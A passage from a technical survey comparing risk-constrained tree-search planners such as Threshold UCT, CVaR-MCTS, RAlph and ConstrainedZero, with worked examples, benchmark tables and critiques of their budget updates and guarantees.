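Each planner made 300 runs in each configuration (a combination of map, limit and other settings). The table shows the percentage of configurations in which each planner kept to the limit, at the longest time allowed per decision. The first figure counts configurations with an average cost of at most Δ. The second uses a statistical test that allows an expected cost of up to Δ + 0.05, a generous margin when Δ is 0 or 0.15.

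| Task (time per decision) | T-UCT | CC-POMCP | RAMCP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid, small maps (25 ms) | 78 / 87 | 59 / 64 | 69 / 79 |
| Avoid, large maps (50 ms) | 76 / 94 | 77 / 94 | 40 / 59 |
| SoftAvoid, small maps (25 ms) | 96 / 99 | 92 / 97 | 70 / 90 |
| SoftAvoid, large maps (50 ms) | 81 / 100 | 91 / 100 | 52 / 67 |
| Manhattan (500 ms) | 75 / 100 | 94 / 100 | 25 / 45 |

In Manhattan, CC-POMCP kept to the limit by declining almost every request. Its reward was as low as a tenth of T-UCT's in configurations where both planners passed the looser test. A designer relying on this table alone would miss this and choose CC-POMCP for the large problems. On the small maps, CC-POMCP was less safe than T-UCT and earned less reward. Kurečka and colleagues attribute the low rewards to the slow convergence of λ, and some of the violations to the faulty budget update.

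T-UCT scores lower on the first measure partly because it uses the whole budget. If a planner's true expected cost is exactly Δ, its average cost will exceed Δ by chance in about half of all configurations, a problem that a planner avoids if it declines every job.

RAMCP collected about as much reward as T-UCT in the configurations where both kept to the limit, except on large SoftAvoid maps, where T-UCT did notably better. But RAMCP often broke the limit. With a limit of zero it was about as safe as the other planners, because it can usually detect whether a policy has any cost at all. It did much worse with higher limits, which require an accurate estimate of the cost. The reward averages leave out configurations in which either planner failed the looser test, so they don't show how much reward RAMCP gained by breaking the limit.

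The comparison of search times is reasonably fair to the older planners, CC-POMCP and RAMCP. Both use the same C++ framework as T-UCT, and Kurečka and colleagues chose the exploration constant that worked best for them. RAMCP also exceeded its time limit, taking 58 milliseconds instead of 25 on the small Avoid maps. Updating whole curves is slow, so T-UCT usually ran fewer simulations than the others. On large Avoid maps, it averaged 1,017 per decision, compared with 2,634 for CC-POMCP.

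T-UCT is less reliable when time is short. On the large Avoid maps with only 10 milliseconds per decision, its average cost was within the limit in 49% of configurations, compared with 73% for CC-POMCP. T-UCT caught up at 50 milliseconds. The likely reason is that T-UCT gives each new leaf the optimistic point (0, 0), and a short search leaves many dangers undiscovered. A designer with a fast control loop should therefore measure T-UCT's cost at the actual time limit, even though the theorem applies.

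Kurečka and colleagues describe T-UCT's trade-offs between cost and reward on the small maps as nearly optimal. They have no exact optimum for the large maps or Manhattan, so the results show only that T-UCT beats two older planners there. Its reward could still be far from the best possible.

### Other criticisms and alternatives

Other researchers have also criticized CC-POMCP's single multiplier. *Addressing Myopic Constrained POMDP Planning with Recursive Dual Ascent* (2024) gives each history in the tree its own multiplier, which starts at the same value as the previous history's multiplier. In the road example, the planner could then penalize risk differently at the junction than in the gully. The method still has to adjust these multipliers by trial and error, whereas T-UCT reads the trade-off from its curves.

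Parthasarathy, Kontes and colleagues (2023), in *C-MCTS*, agree that earlier constrained tree search is too cautious, and attribute this to the cost estimates it gets from simulations during planning. T-UCT also relies on such estimates. Kurečka and colleagues plan to add learned predictions of the Pareto curves, which could replace the simulated run at each new leaf.

Like the earlier rover in its tunnel, a robot that ends up in the gully carries on even though its remaining risk is above the overall limit. *Subprocess-Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2026) rules this out by giving each state its own limit. After every history the agent can reach, the expected cost from that point on must stay within the current state's limit. With a limit of 0.1 everywhere, no policy that takes the road would be feasible. The designer would have to forbid the road or explicitly permit a higher risk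 in the gully.

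## Tree search that limits the worst outcomes: CVaR-MCTS

A limit on expected cost does not distinguish steady small losses from a rare disaster with the same average. Suppose one policy wears down the robot's wheels at a cost of 1 on every mission. Another has no cost on 99% of missions, but on the other 1% the robot breaks an instrument at a cost of 100. Both have an expected cost of 1, so Threshold UCT with a limit of 1 would accept either.

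Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average cost over a chosen worst fraction of outcomes. Over the worst 5% of missions, the first policy still has a CVaR of 1. Under the second policy, a fifth of those missions cost 100 and the rest cost nothing, so the CVaR is 20.

The formal definition uses the value at risk, VaR_α(Z), which is the smallest number that the cost Z stays at or below with probability at least α:

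CVaR_α(Z) = 1/(1 − α) × ∫ VaR_u(Z) du, for u from α to 1

With α = 0.95, this is the average over the worst 5%. The value at risk alone would not reflect the broken instrument, because at least 95% of missions have zero cost, which makes VaR_0.95 equal to 0. *Tail-Risk-Safe Monte Carlo Tree Search under PAC-Level Guarantees* (Zhang, Ghosh and Lan, 2025) also gives a shorter definition, the average of all costs at or above the value at risk. The two definitions agree for continuous distributions but not here, where the shorter one averages over every mission and gives 1.

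CVaR adds little when the only cost is a single terminal failure. If failure costs 1 and has probability p, the CVaR is p/(1 − α), up to a maximum of 1. Limiting the CVaR over the worst 5% of outcomes to 0.5 is then the same as limiting the probability of failure to 2.5%. CVaR is more useful when some failures are much worse than others.

### How CVaR-MCTS searches

CVaR-MCTS, the algorithm of Zhang and colleagues, maximises expected reward while keeping the CVaR of the accumulated cost at or below a threshold Δ. Each node has its own Lagrange multiplier λ and its own budget B, which starts at Δ at the root. One round of the search works as follows:

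1. At each node, the planner takes the action with the highest value of Q + β_R·b − λ × (CVaR estimate + β_C·b − B). Q is the action's estimated reward, β_R and β_C are constants, and b = √( ln N(s) / (1 + N(s,a)) ) is large for actions that the search has rarely tried.
2. It adds a leaf and simulates from it, as in ordinary MCTS.
3. It updates the estimates along the path. The CVaR estimate is the average of the highest recorded costs, so with 1,000 simulations and α = 0.95 it uses the highest 50.
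4. It raises λ if the CVaR estimate is above the budget and lowers it otherwise.
5. It subtracts the CVaR estimate from the budget.

Tail estimates need many samples. In 100 simulations of the policy that sometimes breaks the instrument, there is a 37% chance of seeing no breaks, which gives an estimate of 0. One break gives 20 and two give 40. The term β_C·b is meant to compensate by making rarely tried actions look more dangerous.

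The same b also makes those actions look more rewarding, so the net effect is (β_R − λβ_C)·b. The proofs set both constants to √2, which makes this total negative once λ exceeds 1. The search then avoids actions because it has rarely tried them, and it may never identify a safe one among them. Threshold UCT avoids this problem by lowering the cost of rarely tried actions during the search.

The budget update is also doubtful. Suppose a warning light comes on in 5% of missions, and the instrument breaks in 20% of those missions and in no others. The CVaR at the start is 20, as before. If Δ is 20, the policy is acceptable. But the update then subtracts the estimate from Δ, which leaves a budget of 0 for the rest of the mission even though the robot has not yet incurred any cost.

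Leaving the budget at 20 would not work either. Once the light is on, the worst 5% of continuations all end in a break, so the CVaR is 100. But the missions with the light on are exactly the worst 5% of all missions, so the planner should compare their average cost, which is 20, with the budget. A correct update therefore has to change the tail fraction as well as the budget, but CVaR-MCTS keeps the fraction fixed.

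### The guarantee in numbers

Zhang and colleagues give a "probably approximately correct" (PAC) guarantee, which allows a small error ε and a small probability δ that the statement is false. It assumes that each step costs between 0 and 1, that β_C = √2, and that the estimated CVaR is at most Δ. If the search has visited every internal node at least N times, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

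true CVaR ≤ Δ + ε, provided that N ≥ 4 ln(2K/δ) / ((1 − α)² ε²)

K is the number of separately limited costs. Halving ε or the tail fraction 1 − α quadruples the required number of visits, while adding constraints or reducing δ increases it only slightly. The theorem does not guarantee that the search will find a policy whose estimated CVaR is within the limit.

The proof uses the average cost per step, so ε is on a scale from 0 to 1. In the paper's experiments, the limit is 0.2 per step. The table gives the number of samples required for one constraint at 95% confidence. Its last column uses a sharper bound from *PAC-Bayesian Bound for the Conditional Value at Risk* (2020), assuming a true CVaR of 0.2. With that bound, halving the tail fraction only roughly doubles the number of samples.

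| Worst fraction | ε | CVaR-MCTS theorem | Sharper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.1 | 148,000 | 2,600 |
| 10% | 0.02 | 3.7 million | 64,000 |
| 5% | 0.1 | 590,000 | 5,200 |
| 5% | 0.02 | 14.8 million | 129,000 |

An ε of 0.1 is already half the limit. Threshold UCT averaged about 1,000 simulations per decision on its large maps. With 1,000 visits and a worst fraction of 10%, the theorem's error term is 1.2, which is more than the maximum possible cost of 1. The requirement also applies to every internal node, and nodes deep in the tree may have only a few visits. The guarantee is therefore useless in practice for a planner that has to act within seconds.

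Another problem is that the proof uses N for both the number of simulations and the number of steps in a mission, and explicitly sets the two equal. Taken literally, the proof would require missions of 148,000 steps for the first row of the table, but the missions in the experiments have 20 or 25. If N means the number of independent simulations of one fixed policy, the formula holds, and a standard inequality for empirical distributions gives the same result with an eighth of the samples.

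But a search tree doesn't produce such simulations. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Expected Values*, point out that the samples at a node are not independent draws from a fixed distribution, because the estimates below the node keep changing. Early simulations may follow a policy that the search later abandons, and their costs remain in the CVaR estimate. The sharper bound would still apply to fresh simulations of the finished policy, and running 2,600 of them is feasible.

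A second theorem shows that the total shortfall in reward over T simulations, compared with the best feasible policy, grows no faster than √(T ln T). This shortfall counts only reward, so it can be small even when the search breaks the limit. *Entropic Risk-Aware Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Santos, Silvestrin and colleagues, 2026) reports a dispute about analyses that use logarithmic exploration bonuses, as CVaR-MCTS does. According to Shah, Xie and Xu, the original analysis of UCT assumed an independence that does not hold in a tree. Both of the 2026 papers replace the logarithmic bonuses with ones that grow as a power of the number of visits.

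### A margin for error in the tail

Zhang and colleagues also propose W-MCTS, which adds a safety margin to the CVaR estimate. It uses the highest CVaR of any cost distribution within a certain Wasserstein distance of the observed one. The Wasserstein distance is the smallest average shift in costs needed to turn one distribution into the other.

For example, suppose the instrument breaks in 1% of missions but never in the simulations. Including those missions moves 1% of the probability from a cost of 0 to a cost of 100, which is a distance of 1 and raises the CVaR over the worst 5% by 20. In general, a distance of d changes the CVaR by at most d/(1 − α). W-MCTS sets the distance to ε₀/√N(s), where ε₀ is a constant, so the margin is ε₀ / ((1 − α)√N(s)).

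If the estimate plus this margin is at most Δ, the theorem says that the true CVaR is at most Δ with probability at least

1 − 2/T² − 2·exp(−2ε₀²)

For a confidence of 95%, ε₀ must be about 1.36. With a worst fraction of 10%, a node then needs about 4,600 visits to meet a limit of 0.2, even if no cost has been recorded there. To keep the loss of reward small, the paper suggests a much smaller ε₀, such as √(ln T / T). With T = 10,000 this is 0.03, and the safety theorem then guarantees only that the probability is at least about −1, which is true of any probability.

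The margin also shrinks as the search runs more simulations, even if the simulator is inaccurate. So the theorem does not establish the claim that W-MCTS stays safe when the environment changes.

It's also unclear how the margin affects the search. The margin depends on the number of visits to the state, N(s), not to each action, so all actions in a state get the same margin. For a given λ, it therefore can't change which action has the highest score. It could matter if the planner also used it when updating λ, but the paper adds it only to the selection formula.

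### The driving tests

The first test used 25-step missions on a grid where each hazard cell had a cost of 1. The CVaR over the worst 10% fell below the limit within 2,000 episodes for both new planners, but stayed above it for ordinary MCTS.

The main tests used four tasks in a driving simulator: a highway, an intersection, a racetrack and a roundabout. A crash had the maximum cost of 1, and leaving the lane cost less. The reward combined speed and lane keeping. The baselines were ordinary MCTS, two risk-aware tree searches, and two policy-learning methods, TRPO-Lagrange and CPPO. These are the averages over 30 runs on the highway:

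| Method | Reward | CVaR, worst 10% | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| W-MCTS | 0.836 | 0.236 | 0.148 |
| CVaR-MCTS | 0.763 | 0.298 | 0.221 |
| Risk-Averse MCTS | 0.666 | 0.417 | 0.313 |
| C-MCTS | 0.535 | 0.563 | 0.448 |
| Ordinary MCTS | 0.414 | 0.695 | 0.573 |
| TRPO-Lagrange | 0.342 | 0.739 | 0.651 |
| CPPO | 0.295 | 0.788 | 0.705 |

The order was the same on the other three tasks. But the results don't show that the new planners stay within the limit, which was 0.2 times the mission length. If the table gives costs per step, the limit is 0.2, and both new planners exceeded it on all four tasks. If it gives total costs on a scale from 0 to 1, the limit is 4, and no method could have exceeded it.

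Reward and average cost also add up to between 0.98 and 1.00 for every method on every task, so whatever lowered the cost raised the reward by about as much. A test like this can't show how much reward a designer gives up to lower tail risk. Ordinary MCTS, which maximises reward without any constraint, earned half as much reward as W-MCTS. With enough search it should earn at least as much, so the baseline probably had too few simulations or poor settings.

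The baselines did not include Threshold UCT, which Zhang and colleagues incorrectly describe as pruning branches whose accumulated cost exceeds a hard cap. They also use the name C-MCTS for constrained tree search in general, so it's hard to tell which planner the C-MCTS baseline is.

### Optimising a risk measure without a threshold

The two papers from 2026 build the aversion to bad outcomes into the objective and drop the limit. Santos and colleagues minimise the entropic risk measure of the total cost:

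ERM_β(Z) = (1/β) × ln E[ exp(βZ) ]

The exponential gives high costs extra weight, and a larger β increases that weight. For the policy that sometimes breaks the instrument, the measure is 1.7 at β = 0.01, 18.1 at β = 0.05 and 54 at β = 0.1. As β approaches 0, the measure approaches the mean cost, which is 1.

Its main advantage is that a planner can compute it step by step. In the example with the warning light and β = 0.05, the value is 68.3 once the light is on and 0 if it stays off. Applying the formula to these two values gives 18.1 again. The best action therefore depends only on the state and the time, and the planner needs no budget.

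Santos and colleagues prove that the estimate at the root converges to the optimum, with an error that shrinks like 1/√n after n simulations. But the error bound contains the factor exp(2βR), where R is the largest possible cost. With R = 1 and β = 25, the factor is about 5 × 10²¹.

The experiments went much better than this bound suggests. In one, a robot had to pack groceries into as few bags as possible without crushing or spilling anything. Over 500 episodes, the number of accidents fell from 40 at β = 1 to 7 at β = 25. An older algorithm by Hayes and colleagues, adapted to the same measure, had 40 and 5 accidents, so the new method's advantage is its proof. On two small problems, the new method came close to the exact optimum in 18 of 19 configurations.

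Trinh and colleagues apply CVaR to the lowest rewards. Their planners, CATSO and PATSO, store the whole distribution of returns for each action. CATSO counts how often returns fall near each point of a grid, and PATSO keeps a list of the returns. To choose an action, the planner draws a random distribution for each action that fits the data so far, computes its CVaR and adds an exploration bonus. It passes only the average of the actions' CVaRs, weighted by visits, up the tree.

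This computes a nested CVaR, which applies the worst-fraction average again at every step. In the warning-light example, the nested CVaR is 100 once the light is on. The light comes on in exactly 5% of missions, so the nested CVaR at the start is also 100, while the CVaR of the whole mission is 20. Nesting avoids having to update a budget, but it can be far more cautious than its tail fraction suggests.

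The error in the root estimate again shrinks like 1/√n, with an unspecified constant. The proof assumes a finite depth, bounded rewards and a single best action at each node. It covers CATSO with a fixed grid and PATSO with unlimited memory, but the experiments used an adaptive grid for CATSO and capped the memory for PATSO.

Trinh and colleagues compared CATSO and PATSO with three risk-neutral tree searches on five small problems, but did not test CVaR-MCTS. In a maze with a guard, UCT's policy had a catastrophic outcome in about 62 of 200 runs, CATSO's in 1.3 and PATSO's in none. On a road network, PATSO again had no catastrophic outcomes, but CATSO had 3.4, slightly more than UCT's 2.8.

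Their treasure problem shows the disadvantage of having no threshold. The safe option gives a reward of 2. The treasure hunt gives 500 with probability 0.4 and −10 otherwise, for an average of 194. CATSO and PATSO always chose the safe option, because the worst 25% of treasure hunts all end at −10. A designer who could easily absorb a loss of 10 would prefer the hunt, and a planner with a suitable limit on losses would choose it.

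Without a limit, an optimal policy always exists, and the search can't run out of risk budget halfway through a mission. However, the designer has to choose β and the tail fraction without knowing how many accidents they will allow, which is also the main drawback of a penalty coefficient.

The entropic measure can still be used to check a policy afterwards, because a standard inequality limits the probability of a cost of z or more to at most exp(−β(z − ERM_β)). For the policy that breaks the instrument, the value of 18.1 at β = 0.05 implies that a cost of 100 has a probability of at most 1.7%, while the true figure is 1%. If the designer's limit were 2%, the policy could be accepted, provided the planner's estimate of 18.1 is accurate.

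## Tree search with learned risk estimates: RAlph

Threshold UCT and CVaR-MCTS learn about the environment only from the simulations they run during a mission, and they keep nothing for the next one. RAlph, which Brázdil and colleagues published in 2020, also learns from earlier missions. It trains a predictor on missions run in a simulator, and uses the predictor's estimates at the leaves of its search tree. The name combines "Risk" with the "Alpha" of AlphaZero.

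The rest of RAlph comes from RAMCP, which searches for reward and then chooses an action by solving a linear program over the tree. RAlph was an early method that combined tree search, learning from experience and an explicit risk threshold. It enforces a chance constraint, assumes failure ends the mission, and allows randomised policies.

### One decision

For any state, the predictor returns v, the expected future reward, r, the probability of a later failure, and p, a probability for choosing each action. RAlph uses them as follows:

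1. It runs simulations from the current state, each following the tree down to a leaf. Unless the mission has ended there, RAlph adds every possible outcome of every action below the leaf, with the predictor's estimates for each.
2. It solves a linear program over the tree, which gives a probability for each action.
3. It draws an action from these probabilities and carries it out.
4. It observes the new state, updates the risk budget, keeps the part of the tree below that state, and starts again.

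On the way down the tree, a simulation takes the action a with the highest value of

(V_a − V_min)/(V_max − V_min) + C × p_a × √( ln N / (N_a + 1) )

V_a is the average reward after action a so far, and V_min and V_max are the lowest and highest of these averages. N is the number of visits to the node, N_a the number of times the search chose a there, and C a constant. Risk influences the search only through p_a, which reflects the actions that RAlph chose under the threshold in earlier missions.

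The linear program resembles i-dual's. Its variables include x_h, the probability that the policy produces the history h. Each leaf adds to the objective the reward collected on the way there plus the discounted prediction v_h. The risk constraint, summed over all leaves, is

Σ x_h × r_h ≤ Δ

r_h is 1 for a leaf in a failure state, 0 for a safe leaf at the end of the mission, and the predicted risk for any other leaf. The program also uses the exact transition probabilities, so RAlph needs a complete model even though it learns from experience.

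Brázdil and colleagues set up this program for an example with three states. The agent starts in s with a threshold of 0.6. Action a earns 1, after which the agent either stays in s or enters the failure state t, each with probability 0.5. Action b earns nothing and leads to u, a safe state that the agent never leaves. The discount factor is 0.95. If q is the probability of choosing a, the tree after one simulation has these leaves:

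| Leaf | Probability | Reward so far plus prediction | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| s, after a | 0.5q | 1 + 0.95 × 1 = 1.95 | 0.4 (predicted) |
| t, after a | 0.5q | 1 | 1 |
| u, after b | 1 − q | 0 | 0.1 (predicted) |

The estimated reward is 0.5q × 1.95 + 0.5q = 1.475q, and the estimated risk is 0.2q + 0.5q + 0.1(1 − q) = 0.1 + 0.6q. Since the reward rises with q, the program raises q until the risk reaches 0.6, at q = 5/6. RAlph therefore plays the risky action a with probability 5/6 and b with probability 1/6.

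This example is small enough to find the true optimum by hand. Each play of a has a 0.5 chance of failure, so a threshold of 0.6 allows 1.2 plays on average. The best policy always plays a first and, if the agent survives, plays it again with probability 0.4 before switching to b. It earns 1 + 0.95 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 1.19. The program estimates that its own plan earns 1.23, which is more than any feasible policy can earn. The predictor overestimates the reward from s, and its false alarm about u contributes to the caution on the first move.

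### Updating and relaxing the budget

If the agent had chosen a with certainty and survived, its budget would fall from 0.6 to 0.2, as in the first example of a risk budget. Here it chose a with probability 5/6, so the calculation also includes b. Failure after a contributes 5/12 to the total risk, and b contributes 1/6 × 0.1. Subtracting both from the threshold of 0.6 leaves 0.167. Dividing this by 5/12, the probability of choosing a and surviving, gives a new budget of 0.4, which matches the risk of s that the program had assumed.

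The pseudocode in the paper gives a different answer because it adds up the estimated risks of the other outcomes without weighting them by probability, and divides by the estimated risk of the actual outcome instead of its probability. In the example, this gives (0.6 − 1.1)/0.4 = −1.25. It would also divide by zero whenever the actual outcome has zero estimated risk. This is probably a notation error, since RAlph completed tests with a threshold of zero, but anyone who implements the pseudocode needs to correct it.

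Even a correctly weighted update can let the total risk exceed the limit, because the experiments used the lowest achievable risk for every outcome that did not occur. Suppose the sample-collecting robot has a limit of 0.1 and its road leads, with equal probability, to one of two identical junctions. Each has an icy ledge with a risk of 0.2 and a flat route with a risk of 0. When the robot reaches one junction, the update uses a risk of 0 for the other, so the new budget is 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. The robot therefore takes the ledge at either junction, and the total risk is 0.2, twice the limit, although every estimate is correct. The update fails the first condition that Kurečka and colleagues set for a sound budget, because the average new budget is higher than the old one.

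If no plan in the tree has an estimated risk within the budget Δ, RAlph raises Δ to the lowest risk achievable in the tree and solves the program again. For instance, if the predicted risk of u were 0.65, action a would have a risk of 0.7 and action b a risk of 0.65, so RAlph would raise Δ from 0.6 to 0.65 and play b.

This is sensible when the threshold really is out of reach, because the agent takes the safest action it knows. But after a false alarm, the raised Δ may carry over into the next budget update and leave the agent with a budget of 0.65 for the rest of the mission. Threshold UCT avoids this by lowering the budget instead.

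### How the predictor learns

In the experiments, the predictor was a table with one row per state rather than a neural network. RAlph plays a batch of practice missions and, for each state it visits, calculates the average discounted reward collected afterwards, the fraction of visits followed by a failure, and the average action probabilities it used. It then moves the state's row towards these values by a fraction called the learning rate. With a learning rate of 0.5, a stored risk of 0.1 becomes 0.2 if a failure followed 30% of the visits in the new batch.

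With a table, visits to one state don't improve the estimates for similar states. Measuring a small risk also takes many visits. If a state has a true risk of 1%, there is a 61% chance that 50 independent visits include no failure. This matters more for the low thresholds that a real safety application would use than for the thresholds of 0.05 to 0.25 used in most of the tests.

The table also ignores the remaining budget. Suppose half of the practice missions reach the robot's junction with a budget of 0.2 and take the ledge, while the other half have no budget left and take the flat route. The table would store an average reward of 7 and an average risk of 0.1. When the junction is a leaf, the linear program uses only these averages, so it omits the option of earning 4 at no risk unless the search expands the junction. A Pareto curve, as in Threshold UCT, would keep both options. Training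 also uses a single value of Δ, so the predictions may no longer fit if the designer changes the threshold.

During training, RAlph sometimes explores by altering the action probabilities from the linear program. If the altered probabilities look too risky, it replaces them with the closest ones that satisfy the risk constraint. But when RAlph has had to relax Δ, it treats its risk predictions as too pessimistic. It then explores by ignoring the linear program and drawing actions in proportion to their search scores. This helps it discover that a supposedly dangerous state is safe, but the threshold does not reliably limit risk during training, so a designer should train RAlph in a simulator.

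### Predicted risk and true risk

The linear program limits a plan's predicted risk, not its true risk, so RAlph loses its guarantee even before any error in the budget update. In the example with three states, suppose the predicted risk of s is 0, but the agent's later moves from s have a true risk of 0.4. The program then lets the agent choose action a with probability 1, because the estimated risk of a is 0.5. The true risk is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7, above the threshold of 0.6.

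The error in the plan's risk is the average of the errors at the leaves, weighted by the probability of reaching them. If the predictor never underestimated a leaf's risk by more than 0.05, and the agent later followed the behavior on which the predictions were based, the plan's true risk would be at most Δ + 0.05. The training does not guarantee such a margin. Replanning helps once a danger is close enough for the search to find, but by then every remaining action may be risky.

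Brázdil and colleagues write that with RAlph, "we lose formal guarantees on the solution, but gain in performance." They recommend an exact method from 2012 when guarantees are the priority, and RAlph when handling a large problem matters more. As evidence, they write that the largest benchmark for the exact method had 752 states, compared with about 6.5 million for RAlph.

*Path-Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Teichteil-Königsbuch, 2012) solves a linear program over all states of the model. The constraints can limit the probability of reaching one set of states while staying within another, which covers ordinary risk thresholds. The program needs a discount factor, and discounted risk understates true risk, so the method calculates the true probabilities for each policy it finds. If any of them breaks its limit, the method raises the discount factor, for example from 0.9 to 0.99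 and then 0.999, and solves again. A policy that passes this check satisfies every constraint in the model.

The figure of 752 states appears to be a misprint for 75². Teichteil-Königsbuch tested square grids with up to 75 cells on a side, or 5,625 states. The largest took 719 seconds on a laptop, almost all of it spent on the linear programs. A grid with 3,600 states took 96 seconds, so the running time grew much faster than the number of states.

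RAlph's largest problem is therefore about 1,200 times as large as the exact method's, not 8,700 times. Even this ratio overstates RAlph's advantage over exact planning in general, because the full linear program that Trevizan and colleagues solved for the blocks problem had about 60 times as many states as the 75-by-75 grid. RAlph can clearly handle models too large to write out in full, but nobody ran RAlph and the exact method on the same problems, so the RAlph paper does not show how much reward or safety it gives up on a problem both could solve.

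### Tests against RAMCP

Brázdil and colleagues tested RAlph in four mazes and on two random walks. In the mazes, the robot can turn left, turn right or move forward, and in some of them it may slip to one side. It earns a reward for collecting gold and receives a small penalty for each step. Each time it enters a trap, it has a small chance of being destroyed. In the random walks, the agent repeatedly chooses between a safer and a riskier bet, and fails if it loses all its wealth.

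Both planners had the same number of simulations per decision, between 25 and 100 in the rows below. Each had one hour to complete 1,000 test missions. The times are averages per mission and exclude training.

| Problem (states) | Δ | RAlph: risk | Reward | Time | RAMCP: risk | Reward | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze 1 (20) | 0 | 0 | 40.0 | 8 ms | 0 | 12.8 | 252 ms |
| Maze 1 | 0.1 | 0.094 | 46.8 | 6 ms | 0.082 | 30.8 | 175 ms |
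| Maze 1 | 0.25 | 0.196 | 52.4 | 3 ms | 0.193 | 45.1 | 81 ms |
| Maze 2 (44) | 0 | 0 | 61.0 | 137 ms | timed out | – | – |
| Maze 2 | 0.1 | 0.075 | 65.8 | 90 ms | timed out | – | – |
| Maze 3 (1,136) | 0 | 0 | 281.2 | 108 ms | 0.651 | 92.5 | 294 ms |
| Maze 3 | 0.1 | 0.001 | 281.7 | 154 ms | 0.649 | 93.2 | 287 ms |
| Maze 4 (6,553,600) | 0 | 0 | 1,270.0 | 903 ms | timed out | – | – |
| Maze 4 | 0.1 | 0.062 | 1,311.1 | 1,034 ms | timed out | – | – |
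| Random walk (50) | 0.05 | 0.035 | 23.3 | 68 ms | 0.234 | 17.8 | 548 ms |
| Random walk (200) | 0.05 | 0.007 | 97.3 | 113 ms | timed out | – | – |

RAlph's measured risk never exceeded the threshold, although with 1,000 runs, a measured risk of 0.094 doesn't rule out a true risk slightly above 0.1. RAMCP stayed within the threshold only in the smallest maze. In maze 3, it failed in about 65% of missions with a threshold of 0 or 0.1. Raising its simulations from 100 to 500 per decision reduced the failure rate to 41% but took about five times as long, while RAlph needed only 50 simulations to stay at 1%.

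In the smallest maze, RAlph used randomisation as intended. With a risk limit of 0, every mission earned a reward of 40. With a limit of 0.25, every surviving robot earned 70, but about a fifth of the robots failed. With a limit of 0.1, the survivors' rewards averaged 53.7 and varied widely, which is consistent with a nearly even mixture of a safe and a risky route. The average reward at this limit was 46.8, close to the midpoint between the averages at the other two limits, 40 and 52.4.

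The comparison still favours RAlph in some ways. RAlph trained on 23 processor threads for up to 821 seconds (in maze 4 with a risk limit of 0.1), which is equivalent to about five hours on a single thread, whereas RAMCP had one hour and no training. RAMCP also ran very few simulations. In later tests by Kurečka and colleagues, it ran about 7,000 per decision on small maps and kept to the risk limit in most configurations. The RAlph experiments are good evidence that learned estimates help when the search is short, but a fast implementation of RAMCP is a stronger competitor than the table suggests.

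RAlph often needed less search than RAMCP, even counting training. In maze 1, it added 168 to 311 times fewer nodes to its trees. In maze 3 with a limit of 0.1, it added about three times fewer.

Brázdil and colleagues also say that RAlph explores faster under a strict limit because it avoids dangerous parts of the environment. Their node counts support this only for maze 3 with a limit of 0. In mazes 2 and 4, RAlph added two to three times as many nodes under a strict limit as it did without one.

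The results for maze 4 also suggest that RAlph doesn't always find the best policy. With no limit on risk it earned 1,276, less than the 1,311 it earned with a limit of 0.1. An optimal planner can't do worse without the limit, since it could still follow the same policy. Training without a limit took only 26 seconds, so the predictor may have had too little training. No exact optimum is available for comparison in this maze.

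### A robot that waits for a slip

In one small maze, RAlph found a policy that looks like a malfunction. The top row contains cells A and B, a trap and an empty cell. The row below contains cells D, C and E and the gold. The robot starts in B, and a forward move may carry it one cell to the left or right of its target.

With a threshold of 0, the robot can't drive from C to E, because it might slip into the trap above E. Instead it circles through A, B, C and D. When it drives down from B towards C, it may slip sideways past the trap into E, from where it can reach the gold. If this slip happened on one lap in ten, the robot would need ten laps on average.

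Circling is the only way to reach the gold under a limit of exactly zero, so the robot is correctly following the designer's instructions. A slightly higher limit could allow the direct route and save many steps. The policy also depends on an accurate model of the slips. A robot that slipped less than the designer assumed might circle until its battery ran out. Brázdil and colleagues report that RAlph needed some parameter tuning to find this policy.

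On the random walk, the agent learns a more conventional policy. It mostly chooses the safer bet while its wealth is low and the riskier one later, when a single loss is less likely to ruin it. Near the target, it sometimes returns to the safer bet because the exact distance left affects which bet is better.

### Work since 2020

No published paper appears to have tested RAlph's budget update separately. Kurečka and colleagues left RAlph out of their experiments because they wanted to study the search itself, without learned estimates. Their finding that RAMCP's budget can grow without justification is a reason to check RAlph's update too, though the two planners calculate their budgets differently.

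As of October 2026, there also seems to be no published neural version of RAlph. *Black-Box Hyperparameter Tuning for Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Petrák, 2021), a master's thesis at Masaryk University, worked on tuning RAlph's settings automatically. ConstrainedZero does use neural estimates of failure risk in tree search, but Kurečka and colleagues point out that it solves a different problem. Its policies are deterministic, and it does not track the risk the agent has already taken in earlier random outcomes.

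## Neural failure estimates in search: ConstrainedZero and C-MCTS

Unlike RAlph's table, a neural network can apply what it learns in one state to similar states. Two planners use such networks inside a tree search. ConstrainedZero, by Moss, Jamgochian and colleagues, limits the probability of failure, while C-MCTS, by Parthasarathy and colleagues, limits expected cost.

### What ConstrainedZero learns

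ConstrainedZero extends BetaZero, a version of AlphaZero for POMDPs. Its neural network takes a summary of the agent's belief, usually the mean and spread of each quantity, and predicts the future reward, a probability for choosing each action, and the probability of a later failure.

Training repeats two steps:

1. The planner runs many simulated missions, using the current network in its search. At every step it records the belief, the action preferences from the search, the reward collected afterwards, and a label that is 1 if the mission failed at that step or later and 0 otherwise.
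2. It retrains the network to predict these records. For the failure label it uses binary cross-entropy, a standard loss for yes-or-no outcomes. If 3% of the missions through similar beliefs fail, the best prediction is 0.03.

Summarizing a belief by its mean and spread loses information. A belief that the robot is at one of two doors can have the same mean and spread as a belief that it could be anywhere between them or slightly beyond. The network then predicts the same risk for both, even if the only danger is midway between the doors.

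### How the search uses the estimate

When the search adds a new belief to the tree, the network supplies its failure probability, p′. If the action leading there has an immediate failure probability of p, the total is

p + δ(1 − p)p′

With p = 0.01, p′ = 0.04 and δ = 1, this is about 0.05. A weight δ below 1 makes later failures count for less and so understates the risk, as discounting does. For each action, the planner averages these totals over all simulations to get an estimate F. Among the actions whose F is within the threshold, it picks the one with the best combination of average reward and exploration bonus. It applies the same threshold when it chooses the action to execute.

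The threshold is not fixed. Each belief in the tree has its own threshold Δ(b), which starts at the designer's limit Δ₀. After each update of F, the planner changes it as follows:

- If F is above Δ(b), the threshold rises by η(1 − Δ₀), where η is a small step size.
- Otherwise it falls by ηΔ₀.
- The planner then clips Δ(b) to the range between the lowest and highest F among the actions tried at that belief.

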